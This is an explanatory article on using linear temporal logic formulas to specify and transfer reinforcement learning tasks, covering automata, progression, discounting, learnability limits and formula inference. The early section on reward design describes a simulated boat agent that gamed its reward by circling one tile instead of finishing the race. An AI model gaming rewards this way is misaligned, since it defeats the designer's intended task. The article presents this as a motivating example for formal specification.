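# Transferring temporal logic formulas between reinforcement learning tasks

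## Reinforcement learning and linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the robot eventually reaches the ward" or "the robot never enters the sterile room". It was first used to verify computer programs. More recently, researchers have used LTL formulas to specify tasks in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite for agents that handle many tasks, notes that this use is increasing. Transferring a formula from one task to another means carrying over the formula, or something the agent learned while pursuing it, so that the agent does not start the second task from scratch.

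### Rewards and their difficulties

A reinforcement learning agent acts in steps. At each step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to others, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

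J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

so a reward ten steps away counts γ¹⁰ times as much as the same reward now. The agent does not know the transition probabilities beforehand and has to discover their effects by acting. The word "Markov" stands for an assumption: the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, and the route by which the agent arrived makes no difference.

The designer has to supply the reward, which is harder than it looks. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a warehouse robot that moves boxes. The designer must decide when to reward the robot, how heavily to weigh a collision against a delivery, and how much feedback to give along the way. They describe a reward function as mixing two jobs, specifying the agent's goal and giving it hints that help it learn.

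An agent may learn to collect the rewards meant as hints instead of completing the task. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, by Alechina and Logan, describes a simulated boat race in which the boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and loses a little for moving counterclockwise. The agent learned to shuttle back and forth over one tile and never sailed round the course. Rewarding only a completed task prevents this, but the agent then typically needs a very large number of trials and may still learn the wrong behaviour.

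A logical formula specifies the task without weights. For the warehouse robot, Jothimurugan and colleagues write "eventually g and always not o", where g is the target location and o an obstacle. Each run either satisfies the formula or does not. Training still needs rewards, which an algorithm derives from the formula.

### The language

LTL goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Proof methods of the time mostly assumed that a program takes an input, computes and halts with an output. But an operating system normally keeps running, and it behaves correctly if it answers every request. Pnueli grouped the properties one wants to prove about programs under two main concepts: invariance, where a property holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, where one situation guarantees that another will follow. To express them, he adapted a tense logic studied by the logicians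 Rescher and Urquhart, with two operators, F for "it will be" and G for "henceforth always". His framework covered any system that moves in discrete steps. He listed robot-driving programs among such systems, but his examples all concern ordinary software. Vardi's *From Church and Prior to PSL* (2008) traces how logicians' ideas from the 1950s led to a specification language that had become an industrial standard by 2003.

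Today's LTL adds two operators, X and U. Its formulas start from atomic propositions, which are basic true-or-false statements about the current state, and grow by the rule

φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

where a is any atomic proposition. "Or" and "if … then" follow from "not" and "and" in the usual way. F and G are abbreviations as well: F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ for ¬F¬φ.

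| Formula | Reading | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | a is true at step i |
| ¬φ | not φ | φ is false at step i |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | both are true at step i |
| X φ (also ○φ) | next φ | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ at every step from i to j − 1 |
| F φ (also ◇φ) | eventually φ | φ is true at some step j ≥ i |
| G φ (also □φ) | always φ | φ is true at every step j ≥ i |

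A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. In the table, "eventually" includes the present step, and "until" requires its second argument to become true at some point.

Alechina and Logan use these operators to repair the boat race. One clause of their formula is G(up → X(¬up U right)), where "up" and "right" name two successive arrow tiles. Whenever the boat is on the first tile, it must leave at the next step and stay off until it reaches the second. Three more clauses of the same form cover the rest of the course, so going back and forth over one tile now violates the formula. However, a boat that never touches an arrow tile satisfies all four clauses, because each applies only after the boat reaches a tile. To rule this out, the designer would have to add something like F up. The designer no longer has to tune weights, but someone still has to check the formula for gaps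 like this.

"Linear" means that a formula is true or false of a single run. Leslie Lamport, who coined the name, recalls in a note on *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’* that Pnueli's "not always" confused people. In Pnueli's logic, "it doesn't always rain" means that the rain stops at some point, but most computer scientists took "the program doesn't always produce the right answer" to mean that it might produce a wrong one. That second reading compares different possible futures, which LTL does not do. In a stochastic environment, the same policy can therefore satisfy a formula on one run and violate it on another, so the usual measure of a policy is its satisfaction probability Pr(π ⊨ φ), the chance that a run under π satisfies φ.

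### From states to traces

The full state of a hospital delivery robot might include its position, heading, battery charge and load. Formulas are written using atomic propositions rather than these variables. Here the designer chooses three: p, "the robot is in the pharmacy"; w, "the robot is in the ward"; and s, "the robot is in the sterile room". A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. It returns {p} when the robot is in the pharmacy and the empty set ∅ when it is in the corridor. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) liken the labelling function to a collection of event detectors, and theirs depends on the agent's action as well as the state.

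A run through the states x₀, x₁, x₂, … produces the trace L(x₀), L(x₁), L(x₂), …, and whether the run satisfies an LTL formula depends only on this trace. Two runs with the same trace therefore satisfy exactly the same formulas, even if the robot moved slowly along the wall in one and quickly past the patients in the other. Formulas can also be reused elsewhere because they refer only to labels. The formula here contains no coordinates of this particular hospital, so it keeps its meaning in another building, provided that a labelling function there identifies the pharmacy, the ward and the sterile room.

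The robot's task is to visit the pharmacy, then the ward, and never to enter the sterile room:

F(p ∧ F w) ∧ G¬s.

The inner F w sits inside the outer F, so the visit to the ward has to come at or after a moment when the robot is in the pharmacy. A robot that calls at the ward first and the pharmacy second has not done the job. (Vaezipoor and colleagues have a formula of the same shape for a grid world: go to a red square and then a green one, and do not touch blue.)

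### Safety and liveness

The formula combines a safety requirement with a liveness requirement. G¬s is a safety requirement, meaning that any violation shows after finitely many steps. Once the robot is in the sterile room, it has broken G¬s, and nothing it does later can change that. F(p ∧ F w) is a liveness requirement, meaning that no finite run can violate it for good. However long the robot has idled in the corridor, it could still set off for the pharmacy.

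The whole task belongs to neither class, as is normal. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) showed that every property of infinite runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) showed how to derive these two parts from an automaton for the property. The delivery robot's formula is already split into a safety part, G¬s, and a liveness part, F(p ∧ F w). A monitor that watches the trace can report a violation of G¬s at the step where it happens, but it can never report that F(p ∧ F w) has failed.

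A requirement is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it, even if the robot cannot produce that continuation. A hospital robot with a flat battery, or one trapped behind a door that has locked itself, can no longer reach the ward, although some continuation of its trace would still satisfy F w.

### Finite and infinite traces

LTL formulas are normally interpreted over infinite traces, which suited the operating systems Pnueli considered, but training episodes end. A finite trace can still settle some formulas. F w is permanently true once the robot is in the ward, and G¬s is permanently false once it is in the sterile room. A finite trace can show that the delivery task has failed but never that it has succeeded, because the robot could still enter the sterile room at the next step.

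One remedy is a convention like the one in *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022), which counts "always avoid the lake" as satisfied if the agent stays out of the lake until the episode ends. Another is to rewrite the task with "until". The formula ¬s U (p ∧ (¬s U w)) requires the robot to stay out of the sterile room on the way to the pharmacy and from there to the ward, and it is satisfied when the robot reaches the ward. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses this form for a task in which an agent must reach three items in order without touching lava. The rewritten formula is weaker, though, because it allows the robot to enter the sterile room once the delivery is complete.

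One can also define the operators directly on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined this variant, LTLf, and found it less expressive than it might appear at first sight. Some formulas change meaning in LTLf. On an infinite trace, GF w means that the robot visits the ward infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means only that the robot is in the ward at the last step, because "eventually" can then refer only to that step. F w also changes, because a run now definitively fails it if the run ends before the robot reaches the ward. A designer who copies a formula from a task without a time limit into one with fixed-length episodes may therefore change the requirement even though the formula stays the same.

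### Automaton and progression

To follow a task, the robot needs to track its progress, which it can do with the formula's automaton. This is a finite-state machine that reads the trace one set of propositions at a time and updates its state after each. The automaton for the delivery task needs four states. The table assumes that the robot is never in two rooms at once.

| State | Pharmacy (p) | Ward (w) | Sterile room (s) | Elsewhere |
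|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | to Pharmacy visited | stay | to Violated | stay |
| Pharmacy visited | stay | to Done | to Violated | stay |
| Done | stay | stay | to Violated | stay |
| Violated | stay | stay | stay | stay |

In the trace ∅, {w}, ∅, {p}, ∅, {w}, ∅, the robot starts in the corridor and then enters the ward, but the automaton stays at Start because a visit to the ward before the pharmacy does not count. At the fourth step the robot enters the pharmacy and the automaton moves to Pharmacy visited. It stays there when the robot returns to the corridor, and moves to Done when the robot reaches the ward at the sixth step. If the robot then entered the sterile room, the automaton would move to Violated and stay there, because the prohibition still applies after the errand is complete.

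Progression keeps the same record by rewriting the formula itself. After each step it produces the formula that remains to be satisfied. Write prog(σ, φ) for what is left of φ after a step at which exactly the propositions in σ were true. A proposition becomes true if it is in σ and false if it is not. Progression passes through "not" and "and" to their parts. X φ leaves φ. The remaining rule in the definition that Vaezipoor and colleagues give is the one for "until":

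prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

Either ψ gets its due now, or φ does and the obligation carries over to the next step. For the two abbreviations this comes to

prog(σ, F φ) = prog(σ, φ) ∨ F φ

prog(σ, G φ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ G φ.

Now let the robot enter the pharmacy, so that σ = {p}. Inside the first half of the task, p becomes true and F w becomes "false or F w", which is F w. The whole of F(p ∧ F w) therefore becomes F w ∨ F(p ∧ F w). The second alternative implies the first, so this simplifies to F w. In the other half, ¬s becomes true and G¬s survives unchanged. What remains is

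F w ∧ G¬s.

When the robot reaches the ward, F w becomes true and only G¬s remains. If the robot had entered the sterile room at any point, ¬s would have become false, making the whole formula false. The four formulas that arise (the original task, F w ∧ G¬s, G¬s and false) correspond one-to-one to the four states of the automaton.

A trace satisfies a formula exactly when the rest of the trace, after the first step, satisfies the progressed formula. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) takes this result from earlier work on planning. Its example is an agent that must fetch coffee and then go to the office. The formula for this task, F(c ∧ X F o), has an extra X, which requires the office visit to come strictly later than the coffee. The hospital formula can omit the X only because no place is both pharmacy and ward.

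Progression alone is not enough for recurring tasks, such as patrolling the ward for ever, GF w. This formula progresses to itself, up to simplification, whether or not the robot is in the ward, so it doesn't record past visits. A Büchi automaton can record them. It accepts an infinite trace if its run visits an accepting state infinitely often. For the patrol, the automaton enters an accepting state at each visit to the ward. For the delivery task, the accepting state is Done, where the automaton remains for ever if the robot keeps out of the sterile room. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) combine progression with automata in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*. Alongside the progressed main formula, they track a second formula, here F w. Each time it progresses to true, they signal an accepting visit and reset it.

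For some formulas, the agent must also make a decision. One example is FG d, "eventually stay at the docking station for good", because the robot cannot observe that it will never leave again. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton handles this with a jump that the agent takes when it chooses. By taking the jump, the agent commits to keeping d true at every step from then on. Such an automaton exists for every LTL formula.

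A reward machine, like these automata, is a finite-state machine that reads the true propositions. It also outputs a reward on each transition, for instance 1 on the move from Pharmacy visited to Done. Its purpose is to describe a reward, and a designer can write a reward machine directly, without starting from a formula.

### The extended state

Suppose the pharmacy is at the west end of the corridor and the ward is at the east end. A robot in the middle should turn west if it has not yet visited the pharmacy and east if it has, but its position is the same in both cases. If its policy is based only on position and always picks the same direction, the robot will go back and forth between the corridor and one room. If the policy picks a direction at random each time, the robot will eventually complete the errand, but only after a lot of wandering.

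The reward may also need to depend on the agent's history. Jothimurugan and colleagues observe that no reward defined only on states and actions can express the task of going to a target and then returning to the starting point. The right reward at a place along the way depends on which leg of the journey the agent is on, and the current state and action do not determine the leg.

The remedy is to let the agent learn on the extended state, which combines the environment's state with the automaton's state. The agent can then learn different actions for "corridor, Start" and "corridor, Pharmacy visited". *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) calls this construction a product MDP and uses it to restrict the search to policies without memory of their own, since the automaton supplies all the memory the formula requires. The joint state space is larger (a floor plan with 50 positions becomes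 200 pairs), but the software doesn't have to build it in advance. It keeps track of the current automaton state and updates it at each step with the propositions it observes.

Vaezipoor and colleagues replace the automaton state with the progressed formula, which expresses what remains of the task. They prove that an optimal policy based on the environment state and the progressed formula earns the same expected return as an optimal policy based on the entire history. The policy could instead have its own memory, such as a recurrent neural network that takes in the run so far. They argue against this because the agent then faces a partially observable problem, which is harder in theory, and they report better results without such a memory.

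### A second task

The next day the robot has to collect unused medicine from the ward and return it to the pharmacy. The sterile room is still off limits:

F(w ∧ F p) ∧ G¬s.

The automaton has the same four-state shape with p and w exchanged. A policy trained only on the first task does badly here. It goes to the pharmacy and then to the ward, at which point its own automaton is in the state Done and the policy has no incentive to go back. Abate and colleagues describe this as the general weakness of training on a single formula, because even a small change, such as a different list of items for a warehouse robot to collect, requires retraining. Yet the two tasks have much in common, and what they share can be transferred in three forms.

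All or part of the formula can be transferred. G¬s appears in both tasks, so the designer can copy it unchanged. The copy would also work in a different hospital, as long as the labelling function there marks the sterile room correctly. It contains no information about how to carry out the task, so a robot in an unfamiliar building still has to learn which doors lead where. If nobody has written the requirement down, an algorithm may infer it from runs of the first task and refit it in the second. This can include time limits such as "within 40 steps", which require a more expressive language, metric interval temporal logic (MITL).

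Learned skills can also be transferred between tasks. In the first task, the robot learned to reach the pharmacy and to reach the ward, each while avoiding the sterile room. The second task needs the same two skills in the opposite order. Reusing them saves training as long as the building stays the same and each skill works from wherever the previous one ends. However, a reused skill can fail to account for what the robot must do next. Abate and colleagues give the example of a robot that must approach a shelf and then pick up a hammer. If it considers only the first part, it cannot tell which shelf to approach.

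In the remaining case, the agent transfers a general ability to follow formulas. It trains on many formulas, with the current one as part of its input, and then carries out F(w ∧ F p) ∧ G¬s without having seen that formula in training. This is zero-shot transfer. For it to work, the policy must represent tasks that call for similar behaviour in similar ways, and the agent must learn how a change in the formula should change its actions. Vaezipoor and colleagues trained agents for sets of up to about 10³⁹ tasks, and an agent can practise only a tiny fraction of a set that large.

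## How one formula becomes a training objective

An agent has to learn to satisfy one formula before it can transfer anything to a second. Reinforcement learning algorithms learn from rewards, and the standard construction derives these rewards from the formula. A translation program turns the formula into an automaton, the agent learns on the environment's state extended with the automaton's state, and it receives a reward when the automaton enters an accepting state.

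This is straightforward for a task that ends, such as the version of the delivery task that the robot completes on reaching the ward, ¬s U (p ∧ (¬s U w)). The designer gives a reward of 1 when the automaton moves to Done and 0 otherwise, and ends the episode at Done or Violated. Without discounting, the return is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, so the expected return equals the satisfaction probability. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this idea to several agents. Each agent has its own finite-trace formula and automaton, the automata run in step, and the rewards depend on which of them accept at the end of the episode. A theorem in the paper links the expected return to the satisfaction probability.

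The agent normally sees the automaton's state. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), the agent instead learns a substitute for that state. The paper proves that the substitute is equivalent to the real state if its predictions are accurate enough.

### Tasks that never end

A patrol has no last step at which to give the reward. Suppose the robot must visit the ward infinitely often and never enter the sterile room, GF w ∧ G¬s. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) showed that the obvious scheme, a reward of 1 for every accepting transition (here, every visit to the ward), can favour the wrong policy. The scheme rewards frequent visits, although the formula only requires that they never stop. Suppose one policy reaches the ward every ten steps and never fails. Another has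 a 50% chance of entering the sterile room immediately and otherwise stays in the ward forever. The first earns 0.1 per step on average and the second 0.5, yet the first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5.

Hahn and colleagues found a second problem in an earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues, which used Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of transition sets, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions from the first set only finitely often and from the second infinitely often. The method chooses one pair and derives rewards from it. In the counterexample, an agent starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid, must avoid the opposite corner, and may settle in either of the other two cells. Each move takes it to one of the two neighbouring cells at random. The agent should move once and stay where it lands,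 but each pair rewards only one of the two cells where it may settle. An agent that lands in the other one therefore moves on and risks entering the forbidden corner. If both directions are equally likely, its chance of success falls from 1 to 2/3.

A Büchi automaton has no such pairs to choose between. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and turns its jump into an extra action. The robot takes this action when it guesses that it can now stay at the docking station for good (FG d). The action changes only the automaton's state. If the robot then leaves the docking station, the guess was wrong and the automaton rejects the run.

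Hasanbeig and colleagues use automata that can have several accepting sets, each of which the run must visit infinitely often. For a patrol between the ward and the pharmacy, GF w ∧ GF p, there is one set for each room. If every accepting visit earned a reward, the robot could keep collecting rewards by staying in the ward. They therefore keep a list of the sets still to visit, called the accepting frontier, and reward only visits to sets on the list. Visiting the ward removes its set from the list. When the robot reaches the last remaining set, the list resets to all the sets except the one just visited, so staying put earns no reward.

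The robot in the corridor must act based on which room comes next. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that the frontier can be determined from the current automaton state, so the agent does not have to store it separately. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the automaton so that its state records the visits explicitly.

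Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that, in the limit, their learned policy maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the learning rates are suitable. For continuous states, such as a drone's position, they use neural networks and report experiments but prove no such guarantee.

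The proof also requires a suitable discount, and the patrol example shows that a constant one can fail. One option they suggest is to discount only at steps that bring a reward, so that waiting does not reduce the return. If each reward is 1 and the discount is η, every run that keeps collecting rewards has a return of 1 + η + η² + … = 1/(1 − η), whether it visits the ward every step or every ten steps. The reliable patrol now has twice the value of the risky one, in line with their satisfaction probabilities.

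Hahn and colleagues instead turn the task into reaching a single goal. After each accepting transition, the run jumps with a small probability 1 − ζ to an added goal state, and only this state pays. A run that keeps taking accepting transitions reaches the goal with probability 1, while one that soon stops taking them will probably miss it. If a policy satisfies the formula with probability a, its probability v of reaching the goal obeys

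a ≤ v ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f,

where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its long-term behaviour. The best policy for reaching the goal is therefore also the best for the formula once ζ is close enough to 1. In the proof, (1 − ζ)f has to be smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, and both f and the gap depend on the environment. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ will do in theory.

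In practice, ζ matters even then. Hahn and colleagues trained an agent for 20,000 episodes on a 41-state example with two routes. One route has accepting transitions all along it but ends in a region without any. The other has none until it reaches a region where they recur forever. With a low ζ, the learner rated both routes equally and chose between them at random, so it satisfied the formula half the time. With a high enough ζ, it always chose the correct route. But a high ζ also delays the reward. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) say this is the drawback of their earlier method, because it requires long training episodes, and propose a form of discounting to overcome it.

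### Discounting

Discounting also distorts tasks that end. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for completing an errand and can choose between two routes. Route A is short but passes the door of the sterile room, and the robot fails on it one time in ten. Route B goes around the building and always succeeds. The value of each route is its success probability times γ raised to the number of steps.

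| Route | Success probability | Steps | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 5 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 0.818 | 0.980 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent takes the riskier route, because 15 extra steps reduce the expected return more than a 10% chance of failure does. With 0.999, it takes the safe route. The two routes have equal value when γ¹⁵ = 0.9, which gives a discount factor of about 0.993.

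That threshold applies only to this building. If the safe route took 200 steps, its value at a discount of 0.999 would be about 0.819, and the agent would choose route A again. A designer who moves the formula and the discount to a larger hospital may therefore get a robot that takes more risks, even though the requirement is the same.

The usual remedy is to let the discount approach 1. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, choose rewards and discounts that depend on the state, so that the value of a state approaches the satisfaction probability as γ goes to 1. As with ζ, how close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

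### Which formulas an agent can learn with a guarantee

It can be impossible to say how much training is enough, as *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) showed in an early example. An agent must stay in a good state forever, written G g, and chooses between two actions. The first keeps it there with probability 1 at each step, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1. The second keeps it there with probability 0.999999 at each step, so over an infinite run the agent will eventually leave, and the probability of satisfying the formula is 0. The agent cannot reliably tell the two actions apart with any fixed number of trials.

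Yang, Littman and Carbin turned this into a general theorem in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2022). They use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, in which the designer chooses an error ε and a failure chance δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. It must do this in every environment, using a number of samples that grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

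By the theorem, an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is some number H such that the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. For example, a ∧ X a, "a is true now and at the next step", is finitary with H = 2. The two halves of the delivery task, F w and G¬s, are not finitary. However large H is, a robot that has not reached the ward after H steps may still reach it later, and a robot that has not entered the sterile room may still enter it.

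The proof uses two nearly identical environments. In the first, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to the goal with a small probability q, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second environment swaps the two actions. In each environment, an agent that keeps choosing the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, and one that keeps choosing the wrong action ends in the trap.

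Until the agent has left the starting state at least once, its experience is identical in both environments. It can only guess, and no guessing rule is right more than half the time in both. The probability of never leaving in N attempts is at least (1 − q)ᴺ, so the chance of returning a bad policy is at least half of that in one of the environments. To bring it down to δ, the agent needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − q)

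samples. For δ = 0.1, this comes to 16 samples if q is 0.1, about 1,600 if q is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if q is one in a million. Since q can be arbitrarily small and the agent does not know it, no number of samples fixed beforehand is enough. The argument holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without having to travel there.

Yang and colleagues then extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. Any such formula has an infinite trace that satisfies it but could at any point turn into one that violates it, or the other way round. They label the states of the two environments so that the start, goal and trap produce the parts of this trace and its alternative. With these labels, satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching the goal.

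They also ran existing algorithms, including those of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al., with q between 0.1 and 0.001. The lower q was, the more samples the algorithms needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy. The algorithms did learn in these environments, but a user who does not know q cannot tell when training has run long enough.

The theorem does not apply to discounted rewards because they give little weight to distant events. In the same two environments, with q at one in a million and γ at 0.99, the right action has a value of only about 0.0001, because the agent will probably reach the goal very late. The wrong action has value 0, so it counts as near-optimal for any ordinary error ε. The guarantee covers the discounted objective, under which it hardly matters whether the agent ends up in the goal or the trap.

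### Ways around the limit

The designer can set a deadline, such as "reach the ward within 200 steps." This formula is finitary, and Yang and colleagues prove that every finitary formula is learnable. Plain LTL expresses time bounds clumsily (a proposition that must hold for 100 steps takes a conjunction of 100 terms), so researchers have developed more compact languages. The designer also has to choose the number of steps, and a deadline that suits one building may be impossible to meet in another.

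Knowledge of the environment also helps. If every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability, q can no longer be arbitrarily small, and an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues achieves the guarantee. Fu and Topcu obtain one that depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state. Such bounds may be available for a simulator or a well-studied machine. For a robot in an unfamiliar hospital, someone would have to justify a lower bound on the probability of events that nobody has yet observed. An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues gives up the fixed error instead. It trains for a given time and reports a bound on its error, which may be 1, meaning no guarantee.

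Another option is to change the logic. In the geometric LTL (GLTL) of Littman and colleagues, each temporal operator has a small fixed chance of expiring at every step. "Always g" then requires g to hold only until the operator expires. With an expiry chance of 0.1 per step, an action that leaves the good state once in a thousand steps satisfies the formula with probability about 0.99, compared with 1 for an action that never leaves. A small error in an estimated transition probability therefore causes only a small error in the satisfaction probability, whereas in ordinary LTL it could change that probability from 1 to 0.

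Littman and colleagues proposed GLTL so that a specification would not have to change with the environment. They compare a reward function to a program that should work on all inputs. But expiry acts like discounting. If an "until" operator expires with probability 0.01 at each step, routes A and B again score about 0.856 and 0.818, and the agent takes the risky one, so the expiry rate still has to suit the distances in the building. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a related logic whose operators have discount factors. It gives all operators the same factor because policies for formulas with different factors may need infinite memory.

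### What formulas and rewards can express

Some tasks, such as going to a target and returning, cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the environment's state and the action. Littman and colleagues give another example, in which an agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state (¬b U g). Action 1 takes the agent through a bad state for one step and then to the goal, so it always fails the task. Action 2 has probability q of trapping the agent permanently in a bad state, and otherwise leads to the goal without entering one. Action 2 is therefore better for every q below 1.

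Now suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, with a discount of 0.8. Action 1 leads to a single bad step, with a discounted penalty of 0.8r. Action 2 gets the agent stuck in a bad state with probability q, and the discounted penalty for getting stuck is r(0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 4r. For q = 0.1, the agent chooses action 2, the right choice, whenever r is above 0.16. For q = 0.3, the expected penalty of action 2 is 1.2r, which is larger than action 1's, so no value of r makes the agent choose correctly. The reward fails here because it penalizes every step in a bad state, while the task depends only on whether the agent ever enters one.

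The extended state solves this because the automaton records whether the agent has already touched a bad state, so the designer can penalize only the first contact. The limitation therefore applies to rewards without memory, and a reward machine, which has memory, can express the task.

Rewards can express amounts, which LTL formulas cannot. A hospital may want as many deliveries per hour as possible, or may accept a slower route that saves energy. Littman and colleagues think rewards are most suitable when every outcome has a value in a single unit, such as time, money or energy. They doubt that anyone can assign a meaningful value to scuffing a wall. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) covers both kinds of objective for continuing tasks. Its methods average reward over time and use automata for a class of requirements that includes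 all of LTL.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) mainly addresses the problem that an agent rewarded only for full satisfaction gets too little feedback to learn from. It uses a version of finite-trace LTL in which propositions take values between 0 and 1. For a pole balanced on a cart, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as it tilts. "And" takes the lower of two values, F takes the highest value over time, and G takes the lowest. The agent receives the formula's current value as a reward at every step. If the agent violates a safety formula, all later rewards stay at zero or at a fixed penalty.

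They compared these graded rewards with all-or-nothing ones in 12 simulated environments. The graded version achieved higher task completion in 11 of them, most clearly when swinging up a two-link arm (95% against 5%), though in two grid worlds the difference was under one percentage point. In another grid world, Frozen Lake, the all-or-nothing version did better, with 62% against 59%. The environments' original hand-written rewards still beat the graded ones in nine of the 12. The comparison also favours the graded version in at least one environment, the pole and cart, because task completion there is the average of the same two quantities that the formulas reward. That environment also gives reaching the goal a weight of 2 and staying balanced a weight of 4, although using a formula was supposed to make such weights unnecessary.

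## Inferring a formula in one task and refitting it in another

In the methods described so far, a designer writes the formula. In *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Topcu, 2019), an algorithm infers it from the agent's early runs in a first (source) task. The algorithm then refits the formula to a second (target) task and copies over what the agent learned in the first. Xu and Topcu report finding no earlier work on transfer in reinforcement learning that used similarity between temporal logic formulas.

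The main example is a robot in a 9 × 9 grid. In the source task, it has 40 time steps to reach a green region, stay there for at least 4 steps and then reach a yellow region. In the target task, the regions are in different places and the robot must stay in the green one for 5 steps. The robot does not know where the regions are. Its only feedback comes after 40 steps, when it receives a reward of 100 if it has completed the task and −10 if not.

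### Formulas with time bounds

Xu and Topcu use a fragment of metric interval temporal logic (MITL), in which each temporal operator has a time window. F[1,15] a means that a is true at some step from 1 to 15, and G[2,5] a means that a is true at every step from 2 to 5. The fragment has "not", "and", "or", F and G, but leaves out "until" because formulas with it can be hard to interpret and inference methods seldom use it.

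All time windows in these formulas are finite, so a long enough run determines whether any given formula holds. Yang and colleagues call such formulas finitary, and this is the class that an agent can learn with a guarantee. But the fragment cannot express a permanent prohibition. It can forbid the sterile room only up to a chosen step, such as step 40 in G[0,40]¬s.

The atomic propositions are rectangles in the grid, such as "x is 3 or 4 and y is between 3 and 5". The algorithm finds these rectangles itself, so the designer does not need to supply a labelling function that marks the green and yellow regions. The algorithm builds formulas from four building blocks and their negations.

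| Building block | Reading |
|---|---|
| F[a,b] r | reach region r at some step from a to b |
| G[a,b] r | be in r at every step from a to b |
| F[a,b] G[0,c] r | reach r at some step from a to b and stay for c more steps |
| G[a,b] F[0,c] r | at every step from a to b, be at most c steps away from a visit to r |

The algorithm joins blocks with "and" only if they cover separate stretches of time. For example, F[1,15] G[0,4] r covers steps 1 to 19, because a stay that begins at step 15 lasts until step 19, so the next block must start at step 20 or later. Blocks joined this way form a sequence, and a formula can join several sequences with "or".

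### Inferring the formula

The robot first practises with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values. Q(x, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state x and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step, the algorithm updates one entry:

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α (R + γ max Q(x′, a′)).

Here R is the reward, x′ is the next state, the maximum is over possible next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets how much the new experience changes the old estimate. During this phase the algorithm treats the robot's five most recent states as one state, which gives the robot a short memory.

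Practice lasts 10,000 episodes in each task. In the source task, 46 episodes end with a positive reward, and the algorithm labels these as good. It labels 200 of the rest, chosen at random, as bad. In the target task, it has 19 good episodes and 200 bad ones.

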